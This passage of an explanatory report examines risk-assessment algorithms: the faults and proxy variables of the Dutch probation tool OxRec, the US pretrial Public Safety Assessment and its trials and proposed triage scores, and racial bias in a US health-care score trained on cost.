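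Retraining would have handled the omission better because it would also have adjusted the other weights, including those for income and for a score based on the person's neighbourhood. The law professor Gijs van Dijck warned in 2020 that the neighbourhood score could stand in for ethnicity. The service replied that OxRec contained no ethnic variables, which did not address his concern. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights classes both income and the neighbourhood score as likely proxies for race or nationality, and considers their use lawful only under strict conditions, including proof that they make the tool substantially better. The Inspectorate found no such proof. The service had said that the neighbourhood score changes estimates by only 0 to 2 per cent on average, which makes it hard to argue that the tool needs it.

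The Dutch records also lacked information on severe mental illness, such as psychosis, so the developers tested the model as if nobody had such an illness. That makes little difference to the average for a large group, since only 3 per cent of the Swedish prisoners had one. But the service kept the assumption when it began scoring individuals, and officers cannot enter the illness. People with psychosis therefore get an estimate that is too low, though judging by the developers' list of formulas, only for violence.

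### Three software faults

The service also made mistakes when it built the formulas into its own software. The most serious was swapping the formulas for prisoners and people outside prison. Someone outside prison with a total weight of zero got an estimate of 56 per cent, which is high risk, instead of 44 per cent, which is medium. A prisoner with the same total, leaving aside the weight for length of detention, got 44 per cent instead of 56.

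The software also treated anyone detained for less than six months as if they had not been detained. This second fault did no further harm, because the software had swapped the two groups' formulas and so still used the right one for these people.

The third fault was a weight of 0.512 instead of 0.571 for drug misuse in the estimate of any reoffending. For someone near the middle of the scale, this lowers the estimate by less than two percentage points.

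The Inspectorate used the program code, design documents and version history to trace all three faults to the tool's introduction in 2018.

### What the simulation counted

To measure the effects, the Inspectorate compared the software's results with those of the published Dutch formulas.

| Risk category | Any reoffending | Violent reoffending |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 78.8% | 94.2% |
| Too low | 14.4% | 4.2% |
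| Too high | 6.7% | 1.7% |

A "correct" category is the one the published formula would have given, whether or not the person went on to reoffend. For any reoffending, the average error was 4.9 percentage points when the estimate was too low and 6.2 when it was too high. The errors for violence were smaller because the two formulas for violence are more alike.

These percentages are shares of possible combinations of answers, not of real people. An annex to the report explains that the Inspectorate generated every combination, more than 2.9 million, and counted each one once. A woman with a high income who has spent over two years in prison therefore counts as much as a young man on probation, although officers see far more cases like his. The simulation also included the two missing facts, so the software faults alone did not produce all of the errors.

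Security Management's trade-press article *Risicovol algoritmegebruik door reclassering* soon dropped this distinction, reporting that the risk was assessed wrongly in about a quarter of the service's advice. The report's own summary refers to 21 per cent of "cases" and adds that the correct category would usually have been higher.

For real people, the opposite may be true. The 2011–2012 validation sample shows roughly whom the swap would have affected:

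| Group | People | Effect of the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Outside prison | 6,329 | Estimate too high |
| Detained for less than six months | 6,938 | None, because the second fault cancelled it |
| Detained for six months or more | 1,962 | Estimate too low |

The length of detention was unknown for another 172 prisoners. If later cases were similar, the swap raised the estimates of about three times as many people as it lowered. The simulation probably gave the reverse result because three of the tool's four categories for length of detention cover six months or more. If each category made up a quarter of the combinations, three quarters of them would have used the formula whose estimates are too low. This matches the Inspectorate's finding that 75 per cent of the estimates for any reoffending were too low.

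This comparison covers only the swap, and many of the errors would not have moved anyone across a cut-off. But the service has stored the answers from real cases since 2018, and running the correct formula on them would show how many people got the wrong category.

### Why nobody noticed for seven years

The errors were too small to look absurd. An officer who sees 56 per cent instead of 44 has no obvious reason to doubt it, especially because the software does not show how much each answer contributed. Officers also seldom learn whether the people they assessed reoffended. The service had introduced OxRec partly to make up for this lack of feedback.

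Officers' final judgements matched OxRec's category in 78 per cent of cases, but this agreement is not evidence that the score was right if officers adjusted their views to fit it. They gave their judgements straight after seeing the result and had to justify any disagreement. A training podcast told them that their own judgement was as reliable as tossing a coin. It also suggested that an officer who thought the risk was medium when OxRec's category was low could check whether the percentage was only a point or two below the cut-off. The average error in the simulation was several times larger than that gap.

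No single person or body was responsible for the tool. The Inspectorate found that knowledge about it was scattered across the three organisations, that software testing was inadequate and that nobody had revalidated OxRec since its introduction. The formulas had been published, but nobody compared them with the software.

That comparison would have been the easiest safeguard. A tester could have entered data for a few invented people, including one imprisoned for a year and one never detained, and compared the tool's percentages with those calculated from the published formulas. This would have exposed the swap on the first day. It is also the only practical way to find an error as small as the one in the drug weight.

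Counting the people in each category would also have raised suspicion. Fazel and colleagues had found that very few people outside prison should reach the high category, and the swapped formulas would have put more of them there.

From about 2020, when the first people scored had completed two years of follow-up, revalidation could have found the swap, but only if researchers checked each group's calibration using the percentages that officers saw. An AUC calculated separately for each group would hardly have changed, because the wrong formula still ranks people within a group in much the same order. Recalculating the scores from stored answers with the published formula, as researchers did in the tests of PATTERN, would have tested a tool that the service was not using.

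### Errors and drift

The software faults were errors rather than proxy drift, because nobody decided that people outside prison should have higher scores, and correcting the code restores the tool the service meant to use.

Even with the software corrected, the weights would still come from Swedish prisoners of the 2000s, unpaid work would still count as a job, and suspects would still receive scores from a model tested on convicted people. These changes of population and input are proxy drift. Some were deliberate and made for good reasons, such as leaving out migration background.

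Both the errors and the drift went unnoticed because nobody had the job of checking the tool once it was in use. But they need different checks. A tool that has drifted can pass every software test, because its code still does what the specification requires. To find drift, someone has to compare the people and definitions in current cases with those in the original data, then test whether the weights still predict reoffending.

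### Repair and pause

The Inspectorate warned the heads of the three organisations in July 2025. It thought the service should fix the faults quickly or suspend the tool, but accepted the service's view that suspension would badly disrupt its work. The service corrected the swap that autumn and stopped using OxRec on 12 February 2026, the day the report came out. At the usual rate, officers would have completed about 25,000 more assessments between the warning and the pause.

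Correcting the swap may have created a new error. *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (2026), the justice ministry's reply to the report, mentions the correction and "some adjustments", but does not say whether the service also fixed the six-month rule. If the service did not, people detained for less than six months began to get the wrong formula once the swap was corrected. They made up 76 per cent of the prisoners in the validation sample.

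On 15 December 2025, five months after the warning, the service updated its entry in the government's public Algorithm Register, *OxRec (Oxford Risk of Recidivism Tool)*. The service listed the tool as "In use", described the weights as scientifically based and said it was repeating the Dutch validation, but did not mention the faults.

Members of parliament asked why the pause had taken so long and what harm the errors had done. In one written exchange, *Vragen van het lid Struijs (50PLUS) aan de Staatssecretaris* (Struijs and Van Bruggen, 2026), the state secretary for justice, Van Bruggen, answered that the service had needed time to agree new working methods. Van Bruggen also said that nobody could now establish whether officers would have given different advice, because their advice rests on human judgement that cannot be reconstructed.

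That is true of any single case, but researchers could estimate the overall effect. They could recalculate the correct scores, find people whom the swap had pushed into a higher category, and compare the advice about them with the advice about similar people whose category was right. The ministry has reason to want an answer. Officials at the Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid wrote in an internal note, *Beslisnota beleidsreactie rapport Risicovol algoritmegebruik* (2026), that probation advice influences decisions such as whether to hold a suspect before trial.

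In a second exchange, *Vragen van het lid Coenradie (JA21) aan de Staatssecretaris* (Coenradie and Van Bruggen, 2026), State Secretary Van Bruggen said there were no known cases of people wrongly receiving harsher punishment because of the tool, which is weak reassurance if nobody can check. Van Bruggen also called protecting society a core goal of the service, and said the service would remove income or the neighbourhood score only if using them turned out to be unjustified discrimination.

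During the pause, officers continue to assess risk without OxRec, and colleagues review their judgements. The service has accepted all the Inspectorate's recommendations, which include regular validation and retraining. It is also examining whether EU rules on AI apply to its tools. It plans to bring OxRec back after a full check of the software. The government promised parliament a progress report in autumn 2026, but appears not to have published one by early December.

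## The Public Safety Assessment: predicting risk or predicting who benefits

Dutch probation officers recommend conditions that might prevent another crime, but even when its software works correctly, OxRec estimates only how likely someone is to reoffend, not whether a condition would reduce that likelihood. PATTERN has the same limitation when US prison staff use it to choose programmes. Researchers have studied this limitation closely in the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), an American tool that informs pretrial release decisions rather than sentencing.

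The Laura and John Arnold Foundation, now part of the philanthropy Arnold Ventures, developed the PSA in 2013. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research (APPR), a national initiative, helps courts use it. According to APPR's *About the Public Safety Assessment*, judges consider the scores when deciding which conditions of release, if any, will help people attend court and obey the law. To decide that, a judge needs to know how much each condition would help, but the PSA estimates risk.

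### What the score predicts

The PSA predicts whether someone released before trial will fail to appear in court, be arrested again, or be arrested again for a violent offence. A missed hearing counts as a failure to appear if the court responds with a warrant or something similar. A citation or summons can count as an arrest even if the person is not taken into custody.

APPR's *How the PSA Works* lists the nine factors that earn points, which cover age, a violent current charge, pending charges, earlier convictions, missed court dates and past incarceration. Race and sex are not among them. The points produce two scores from 1 to 6, one for failure to appear and one for new arrest, and a flag for a higher risk of violence. The violence prediction may be the weakest. UNM Institute for Social Research's *Statewide Validation of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) in New Mexico* found that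 the tool was less able to distinguish between people by their risk of violent crime.

### One score, many policies

The scores come with no recommendation. Each jurisdiction writes its own matrix, a grid that matches every combination of scores to a level of release. Judges, prosecutors, public defenders and other local officials choose the level for each combination. *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?* (2022) notes that their choices usually reflect local goals and values, the law and the available resources.

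The policy can therefore change while the score stays the same. The courts that first adopted the PSA used a "Decision Making Framework", which could recommend detention or money bail. In 2018, Arnold Ventures replaced it with a "Release Conditions Matrix", for use only after a judge has decided to release someone. APPR's *Responsible Use of the PSA* urges the early adopters to remove detention, money bail and automatic increases for serious charges from their grids. It also advises against colouring the high-score boxes orange or red, because those colours could alarm judges.

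Local practice still varies, so the same two scores could lead to different treatment. In a matrix published by the City of New Orleans, the highest risk level leads to a detention hearing, after which the person could be jailed. In Davis County, Utah, high-risk people get extra court reminders or other support, according to Utah Courts' *Pretrial Release Conditions Matrix*.

This separation is an advantage over most of the sentencing tools because anyone can read the policy in the grid. The scoring rules can differ between courts, since APPR's *PSA Scoring Manual* (2022) clarified them but let courts that had already validated the tool keep the 2020 rules. APPR's *PSA Requirements* (2022) advises revalidation every few years, but revalidation tests the score, not the grid.

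Most grids assign the closest monitoring to the people with the highest scores. APPR's *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix* justifies this with the risk principle, but the research it summarizes supports that principle only in part. In two studies, monitoring improved court attendance most among people at moderate or higher risk. Studies have generally not found that monitoring reduces arrests. One found a benefit only after 180 days of monitoring, and a judge cannot know in advance how long it will last.

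### Two possible results for each person

Statisticians describe the effect of a decision by comparing potential outcomes, which are the results a person would have under each option. If a judge can either release someone on a promise to return or require cash bail, that person has one potential outcome for each choice, but nobody can observe both.

*Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) uses the two results to define four types of people. The table also shows the chance that each of two invented defendants, C and D, belongs to each type.

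| Type | If released | If bail is required | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | No rearrest | No rearrest | 53% | 69% |
| Backlash | No rearrest | Rearrest | 2% | 1% |
| Preventable | Rearrest | No rearrest | 4% | 16% |
| Hopeless | Rearrest | Rearrest | 41% | 14% |

A risk score estimates the chance of rearrest after release, which is the sum of the preventable and hopeless rows. That chance is 45 per cent for C and 30 per cent for D. The treatment effect of bail is the preventable row minus the backlash row. Bail lowers C's chance of rearrest by 2 percentage points and D's by 15. As with A and B in the earlier example, the intervention helps the riskier person less.

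*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, a 2025 working paper by Liu, Raji and colleagues, examines when officials can safely rank people by risk. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella needs only a forecast, because the umbrella's effect is already known. If a cash payment almost always prevents homelessness, a city can give it to the people most likely to become homeless. Ranking by risk also works if an intervention cuts everyone's risk by the same proportion, because the people at highest risk then get the largest reductions.

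Agencies have other reasons to use baseline risk, meaning risk without the intervention. Treatment effects are much harder to estimate. An agency may also believe that the people in most need should come first, even if others would gain more. Liu and colleagues accept this belief as a moral argument but want agencies to make it openly. The argument is stronger for housing or counselling than for an ankle monitor, which restricts the person who wears it.

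Whether higher-risk people benefit more has to be checked for each intervention. Liu and colleagues describe a 2003 study of a US programme that used a model to predict which unemployed people would stay on benefits longest and required them to use services. The model's predictions were more accurate than those of models in other states, but they were generally unrelated to how much the services helped.

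### Supervised release in Cook County

Cook County, Illinois, used a PSA matrix to recommend supervised release, which there meant electronic monitoring, for people whose scores were above a cut-off. *Mind the Gap* (2023) used the county's public data to study such recommendations, with failure to appear as the outcome. Liu and colleagues use the same case to compare targeting by risk with targeting by effect.

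The researchers estimated how much supervision reduced missed court dates for people of different races at each level of risk. The average reduction was slightly larger for riskier people, so using the matrix to assign supervision was slightly better than assigning it at random. But at a given level of risk, the estimated benefit was larger for white non-Hispanic defendants than for black or white Hispanic defendants. A single risk cut-off would therefore assign supervision to some people who gain little from it and not to others whom it would help more.

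Ranking people by the effect of supervision would raise a question of fairness, because it would treat people with equal risk differently. The estimates also come from court records rather than a randomized trial, so any unrecorded reasons judges had for choosing supervision could bias them. Liu and colleagues say the data are not enough to recommend a policy, but the data do show that the matrix relied on an assumption about who benefits, which officials could have tested.

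### The Dane County trial

In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers from Harvard's Access to Justice Lab tested what happens when court commissioners, who decide on bail, see the PSA. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, court staff calculated the scores for every eligible case. The commissioner received a printout with the scores and a recommendation from the local matrix only if the case number ended in an even digit. Prosecutors could not manipulate the case numbers, because a clerk assigned them in order.

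The commissioner's main choice was between a signature bond, which requires only a signed promise to return, and cash bail. In *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) analysed 1,891 people's first cases from the first year. They found that the assessment had little overall effect on decisions or defendants' behaviour, and concluded that its recommendations might be too severe unless a court considers a missed court date or a new crime very harmful.

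The matrix was harsher than the commissioners. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024), which uses the same interim data, reports that the matrix recommended cash bail in 36 per cent of the cases in which the commissioner did not see the recommendation. Commissioners required bail in 25 per cent of those cases. When they saw the recommendation, they agreed with it about 6 percentage points more often, but their overall use of bail hardly changed.

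*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, January 2024) reports the final results. Decisions moved modestly toward the recommendations. Among people with a score of 5 for new arrest, 45 per cent got a signature bond when the commissioner saw the PSA, compared with 58 per cent when the commissioner did not. Bail of $500 or less accounted for most of the difference. The changes in decisions had no detectable effect on later outcomes. New criminal activity occurred in 28 per cent of cases with the PSA and 27 per cent without it. Violent arrests, missed court dates, days in jail and measures of racial fairness did not change significantly either.

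Danser and colleagues tentatively suggest two explanations. One is that the PSA did not separate high-risk from low-risk people well in Dane County, where people with high scores missed court only a little more often than people with low scores. The other is that bail deters very few people. By their estimate, only about 5 per cent of those arrested would misbehave on a signature bond but not on bail, the group termed preventable in the triage paper. If that is right, even a perfect risk score could have prevented little misbehaviour through bail decisions.

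Results elsewhere have looked better. MDRC's *Evaluation of Pretrial Justice System Reforms That Use the Public Safety Assessment* found that Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, released more people without an increase in missed court dates or new charges. But the county adopted the PSA alongside other policy changes, and the reforms may have worked mainly because judges began releasing people they would previously have held. Dane County's trial isolates the effect of showing a commissioner the score and recommendation. Before the results were known, Clark-Bernhardt (2019), in *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*, announced that Dane County would print the PSA for all eligible defendants in custody from January 2020.

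### How a triage score works

In June 2026, several of the researchers behind the trial proposed triage scores as an alternative to risk scores. A triage score estimates the chance that a person belongs to each of the four types. Officials then give each combination of decision and type a utility, a number for how good or bad the result is. With two decisions and four types, they need eight utilities.

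Imai and colleagues derive the eight from a few costs. A rearrest after release costs 1. The other numbers are:

- c, the cost of requiring bail, including the burden on the defendant
- k, the cost of a rearrest after bail, from 0 to 1
- r, the regret if the judge requires bail for someone who would have stayed out of trouble on release

The regret is k × r when a judge releases someone who would also have stayed out of trouble on bail. The next table shows the total loss from each decision when c is 0.1 and r is 0.5.

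| Type | Release, k = 0 | Bail, k = 0 | Release, k = 1 | Bail, k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Backlash | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 1.6 |
| Preventable | 1 | 0.1 | 1.5 | 0.1 |
| Hopeless | 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 1.1 |

When k is 0, preventable and hopeless people have the same costs, so bail seems equally worthwhile for both, although it changes nothing for hopeless people. A risk score treats the two groups alike in the same way. When k is 1, bail is better only for preventable people.

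Let p₀ be a person's chance of rearrest after release and p₁ the chance after bail. Adding up the costs shows that bail is the better choice when

p₀ − k × p₁ > (c + r × (1 − k)) ÷ (1 + r)

With k at 0, the left side is the person's risk and the cut-off is 0.40, so C, at 0.45, gets bail and D, at 0.30, does not. With k at 1, the left side is the treatment effect and the cut-off is about 0.07. D now gets bail, because bail lowers D's risk by 0.15, and C does not. Changing k reverses both decisions, although the predictions for C and D stay the same.

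A k of 0 means a crime does not matter if the judge required bail. That is hard to defend as a public safety policy, since the victim is no better off because bail was required. It fits better with a judge who expects to be blamed for a crime only after releasing someone without bail.

### What the method has to assume

Nobody sees the same person under both decisions, so data cannot reveal how many people belong to each type without further assumptions. Imai and colleagues avoid this problem by requiring the utilities to be additive. The total is one number for the result that happened plus another for the result that would have happened under the other decision, and neither number may depend on the other. They then need to estimate only p₀ and p₁, separately.

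This means, oddly, that releasing a safe person carries a penalty of 0.5 in the table when k is 1. Nothing went wrong, but the penalty applies because bail would have gone well too. Most people would probably want to count regret only when the other decision would have been better, but additive utilities cannot express that. Imai and colleagues also acknowledge that with only two decisions, an ordinary utility function without regret can produce the same choices. Regret adds something new only when there are more options, such as low bail, high bail and detention.

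Estimating p₀ and p₁ also requires assuming that people who got bail are comparable with people who did not, once the researchers account for everything on record. This would be implausible in most courts, because a judge hears arguments and sees how the defendant behaves. But the data come from a different PSA trial, in four Utah counties, where judges made the first decision from paperwork alone. The researchers obtained this paperwork, including the police officer's account of the arrest, and used a language model to turn the text into data. The assumption could still fail if judges' own online searches revealed information missing from the data.

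The Utah data cover 9,855 cases. Judges there were harsher than the matrix, whereas judges in Dane County, Wisconsin, were more lenient. Without the PSA, Utah judges required cash bail despite a recommendation to release in 52.7 per cent of all cases. With it, the figure was 46.1 per cent. Whether the recommendations accompanying the PSA were harsher or more lenient than judges' own decisions therefore depended on the local matrix and what judges already did.

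Imai and colleagues searched for the simple decision rule with the highest utility under many values of c, k and r. The best rule often differed between risk scores and triage scores, even when the cost of bail was the same. For missed court dates, with r at 0.1, raising k made the best rule recommend much less cash bail. Judging by the formula, this is because once a missed date counts even after bail, there is little reason to require bail from people who would miss court anyway. Whether judges did better with or without the PSA also depended on the utilities. These results illustrate a method, and the researchers have not built a triage score that a court could use.

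### Outcomes that nobody sees

Courts also have trouble testing and updating an ordinary risk score, because their decisions determine which outcomes they observe. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. Suppose 100 people have the same score. Judges detain 40 and release 60, and police rearrest 12 of those released. If a developer counts the detained people as not rearrested, the estimated risk is 12 per cent. If the developer leaves them out, it is 20 per cent. But if all 40 would have been rearrested after release, the risk without detention would have been 52 per cent.

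A randomised trial solves part of it. Ben-Michael and colleagues count two kinds of error: giving a signature bond to someone who is then rearrested, and requiring bail from someone who would not have been. Let B be the number of people given bail, R the number rearrested after a signature bond, and W the number who would be rearrested if everyone got a signature bond. Of the people given bail, W − R would have been rearrested, so the rest are errors. The total is

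R + B − (W − R) = B + 2R − W

Nobody knows W, but random assignment makes it about the same share of both groups, so it cancels out in a comparison between them. In the Dane County data that Imai and colleagues published in 2020, B was 238 and R was 211 among the 943 people whose commissioner did not see the PSA. Among the 948 whose commissioner saw it, B was 243 and R was 202. The error rate was therefore less than 2 percentage points lower with the PSA, and Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant improvement.

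The researchers could calculate only a range for the matrix's performance without a commissioner, because nobody followed it automatically. Even so, it made significantly more errors than the commissioners on missed court dates and violent arrests. It tended to recommend bail for too many people who would have behaved well without it. But the researchers' definition of an error still concerns risk, because it treats bail as correct for a hopeless person even though bail achieves nothing in that case.

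### Predictions that change the outcome

Using a risk score can also change the outcomes in the data used to train its next version, which researchers call performative prediction. Suppose 40 per cent of people with a pending charge miss court, and a county sends reminders to any group whose predicted risk is above 30 per cent. The reminders reduce the rate to 24 per cent. A tool retrained on the new data will put the group's risk below 30 per cent, so the county will stop the reminders and the rate will return to 40 per cent. The retrained tool correctly predicted the rate with reminders, but the county needed the rate without them to decide who should get them.

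The opposite mistake occurs when a county reforms its courts and keeps the old model. Liu and colleagues borrow the term "zombie predictions" for scores that overestimate risk because the data behind them predate reforms such as better pretrial services. They recommend estimating risk separately under each decision, so that a prediction does not depend on how often officials intervened in the past. That requires data on similar people who did and did not get the intervention. A county that sends reminders to everyone above a cut-off will stop producing such data, unless it withholds some reminders at random or staggers their introduction.

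### Does writing down utilities settle the purpose?

A sceptic could object that setting utilities doesn't resolve disagreements about the algorithm's purpose. Officials who disagreed about whether it was public safety or liberty will now disagree about whether c should be 0.1 or 0.5, and a trial can't determine the right value. They could also adjust the utilities until they get the recommendations they want, much as Philadelphia's probation department changed its error ratio to fit its staffing.

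A matrix already contains value judgements without stating them, though the sceptic is right that numbers cannot resolve a disagreement about values. Liu and colleagues note that the cut-offs in a widely circulated PSA matrix have no clear origin. If a county published its utilities, a defence lawyer could object that k was 0, but nobody can see k in a grid of release levels.

Writing down the utilities can also narrow a dispute. If bail prevents misconduct by about 5 per cent of people, as in Dane County, and k is 1 with no regret (r = 0), requiring bail from everyone is worthwhile only if it does less than a twentieth as much harm as the misconduct. Raising r to 1, the highest value in the Utah analysis, raises that limit only to a tenth. Many people who disagree about how much harm bail does would agree that it exceeds both limits. They could still disagree about requiring bail from a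 small group whom it deters much more, if anyone can identify that group.

The utilities do not solve the problem that a recorded outcome can change in meaning. In Utah, the "crime" that is given a cost of 1 is an arrest or citation for an offence that could lead to jail. If police stopped making arrests for drug possession, the remaining arrests would on average be for more serious offences, and a cost of 1 would understate their harm relative to the cost of bail. To keep the same purpose, officials would have to raise the number.

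## A health-care score trained on cost: the same problem outside criminal justice

Nobody has a full record of who commits crimes, so researchers testing a sentencing tool can only estimate how far arrests differ from offending. Hospital records, however, show both what a patient's care cost and much about how ill the patient was. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, used such records to study a commercial score that predicted cost, although hospitals used it to find patients who needed more care. They then changed only the outcome that a model was trained to predict, to see which patients it would select instead.

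### The programme and the score

Hospitals use the score to fill places on "high-risk care management" programmes for patients with complex health problems. The programmes provide extra appointments and dedicated nurses, which is expensive, so places are limited. By industry estimates, US health systems and insurers apply scores of this kind to about 200 million people a year.

The hospital in the study scored its patients every year. It automatically identified those above the 97th percentile for the programme and referred those above the 55th to their own doctors, who considered whether the programme would help. Like Virginia's quota for diverting offenders, a percentile cutoff sets how many people qualify but not how great their need must be.

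Ideally, the hospital would choose the patients whom the programme would help most, but that requires estimating a treatment effect. Health systems instead assume that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most. The developer needed a recorded outcome to represent need, and chose a patient's total medical costs in the following year.

Predicting cost was a reasonable choice because sick people usually cost more, insurers already have detailed records of what they pay, and the programme was partly meant to save money. It was also standard practice. The Society of Actuaries compared ten widely used algorithms, including this one, by how well they predicted cost.

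### Equal costs, unequal illness

Obermeyer and colleagues studied 6,079 black patients and 43,539 white patients between 2013 and 2015. The score did not use race, and it predicted cost about equally well for both groups. At the median score, care went on to cost an average of $5,147 for black patients and $4,995 for white patients.

Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile of scores, black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Laboratory tests and blood pressure readings also showed that black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia at a given score.

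This happened because hospitals and insurers spent less on black patients than on equally ill white patients. Among people with the same number of chronic conditions, black patients cost $1,801 less a year. Everyone in the study had insurance, but poorer patients may still lack transport or time off work, and some black patients distrust doctors or get worse treatment from them. A model that predicted cost more accurately would therefore underestimate black patients' illness more. Unequal spending distorts a cost score much as unequal policing distorts a rearrest score.

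To measure how the gap affected selection, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients above the 97th percentile with sicker black patients below it, until black and white patients at that line were equally ill. The black share of patients above the line rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

That figure measures the gap, but it is a poor forecast of what a better model would achieve. The researchers made the swaps using the illnesses patients turned out to have, information no model would have in advance. Every swap also replaced a white patient with a black patient.

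### Three outcomes, three groups of patients

The experiment with new models gives a more realistic estimate. Obermeyer and colleagues trained three models in the same way on two-thirds of the data, again without race, and tested them on the rest. The first predicted total cost, the second predicted avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third predicted how many chronic conditions would flare up during the year. The table describes the top 3 per cent of patients under each model.

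| Outcome the model predicted | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The three middle columns show how much of each outcome's total, across everyone tested, came from the selected patients. Each model did best on the outcome it was trained to predict, but the models never differed by more than 4.4 percentage points on any outcome. The black share of the selected group was nearly twice as high under one model as under another. The hospital could have used any of the three models and described its purpose in the same words.

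Total cost was probably the wrong outcome to predict, even for a hospital that wanted only to save money. These programmes save money mainly by preventing emergencies, and they increase spending on primary care and help at home, so avoidable cost is closer to the financial goal. On that measure, the model trained on illness did almost as well as the one trained on total cost (18.2 per cent against 18.7).

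Doctors did little to correct the score. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2 per cent were black. If the hospital had picked patients at random while keeping the same enrolment rate at each score, the share would have been 18.3 per cent, not significantly different. Picking the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions at each score would have raised the black share to 26.9 per cent.

### Why this was easier than sentencing

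The hospital had diagnoses and blood tests, which measure its target outcome, illness, imperfectly but much better than bills do. Because the data contained both cost and illness, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues could also use them to examine when to leave a predictor out, without simulating the true outcome as they did for crime. The hospital also continued to record the health of patients it did not select, whereas a court cannot observe what someone in prison would have done outside.

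The decision was also easier because it gave people help. If the hospital selects someone who doesn't need the programme, it wastes a place another patient could have used, but nobody loses their liberty. Correcting the outcome measure also moved help towards patients who had been getting too little. In sentencing, a more accurate measure could increase punishment for a disadvantaged group. For example, if police in a city like Memphis solve few assaults, a tool that corrected for this would give higher scores to many of its residents.

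The cooperation of the health score's developer also mattered. The company repeated the researchers' analysis on its own data from 3,695,943 insured patients and confirmed the result, whereas Northpointe disputed ProPublica's findings about COMPAS. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The company and the researchers then used the same patients and predictors to predict a combination of health and cost, and the excess fell by 84 per cent, to 7,758 conditions.

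### What changed in practice

The 84 per cent reduction came from a test on stored data, and the researchers hoped to include the improvement in a later version of the product. In October 2019, New York's health and financial services departments wrote to UnitedHealth Group, whose Optum business made the score. FOX 5 NY's *NY investigating UnitedHealth over use of allegedly racially biased algorithm* reports that they told the company to show that the product, Impact Pro, was not discriminatory or stop using it. UnitedHealth defended the product, according to Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019).

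Other companies sold similar scores, and many did not change them. Obermeyer (2024), in *AI will transform medicine and the health care system*, told a US Senate committee that many of the biased algorithms were still in use and that developers were still advertising cost predictions as predictions of "health risks" or "health needs". Obermeyer proposed that public programmes such as Medicare should pay for a tool only if its developer states plainly what it predicts, and should have the predictions tested on independent data.

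### Bias in the replacement outcome

A count of chronic conditions has its own label bias, because a patient has to see a doctor to get a diagnosis. *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues, 2021), a guide for organisations that want to check their algorithms, describes diagnoses and laboratory results as much less biased than cost, but not free of bias. It rates tools that predict the onset of a disease from diagnosis codes as having a high risk of bias, since the chance of getting a code depends on the doctor, the hospital's billing and the patient's insurance.

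If black patients are less likely than equally ill white patients to be diagnosed, the true gap in illness was larger than 4.8 conditions to 3.8, and a model trained on diagnoses would still select too few black patients. This bias would run in the same direction as the bias in cost, so it does not weaken the case for switching from cost to diagnoses, but the switch would correct only part of the problem.

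Two papers from 2026 discuss how such errors get into medical records. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* warns that developers may count untested patients as not having the disease. *The Label Is Not the Disease* concerns the delay before a disease appears in diagnosis codes. If the delay is longer for people who seldom see a doctor, a model trained on recent diagnoses will underestimate their needs.

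A health system can sometimes collect the missing information. The playbook describes an organisation that wanted to offer diet and exercise programmes to people with high blood sugar. It trained a model only on patients whose blood sugar had been tested, applied it to everyone, and planned to send home testing kits to untested patients with high predicted blood sugar. Early results suggested that this group was disproportionately made up of patients of colour and people in poorer neighbourhoods. The model could still be wrong about untested patients, but the home tests would reveal its mistakes.

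*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) compared the same three outcomes with a different method, estimating how much data a model would need to learn the patterns among black patients and among white patients. A large difference suggests that the same label describes different kinds of people in the two groups. Among high-risk patients, the study found a clear difference when the outcome was total cost but no significant difference when it was chronic conditions. Some difference remained among lower-risk patients.

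This supports using chronic conditions to choose the patients at the very top, but it is weaker evidence for people further down the ranking. The researchers also used public data based on the original study, so this is not an independent replication. If doctors had failed to diagnose some patients in both groups, the groups could look alike even though the outcome measure was wrong for both.

Even a perfect measure of illness would not identify who benefits from the programme. *New healthcare payment models*, a 2025 study, examined the risk scores that Medicare uses to adjust payments to insurers. At every level of risk, most patients had no hospital stay, and a small minority accounted for most of the stays. The study concludes that such scores cannot reliably identify who would benefit from extra help. Its figures mainly show that one person's hospital stays are hard to predict, and a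 group with more stays may still be the best place to look for people who would benefit. But the figures give little support to the assumption that the patients with the highest scores gain the most, and changing the outcome a score predicts does not test that assumption.

### Comparing outcomes as a test

Ordinary accuracy checks would not have found the problem with the cost score. The playbook therefore advises organisations to write down what an algorithm should ideally predict, compare that with what it actually predicts, and try retraining it on something closer to the ideal. The playbook applies the same reasoning to arrests and convictions.

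In *Multi-Target Multiplicity*, Watson-Daniels, Barocas and colleagues (2023) developed a way to measure how much each person's selection depends on the choice of outcome. They call a person "flippable" if one reasonable outcome, or weighted mix of outcomes, would select them and another would not, and "stable" if every choice gives the same decision. Using the public version of the hospital data, they found that switching outcomes affected many more of the selected patients than switching between almost equally accurate models of a single outcome. Singh and Castillo's 78 models of return to prison all predicted the same outcome, so the disagreements among those models may understate how many prisoners' categories depend on developers' choices.

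An agency could apply this test to any deployed score in four steps:

1. List the outcomes that the stated purpose could justify, with reasons, before seeing any results.
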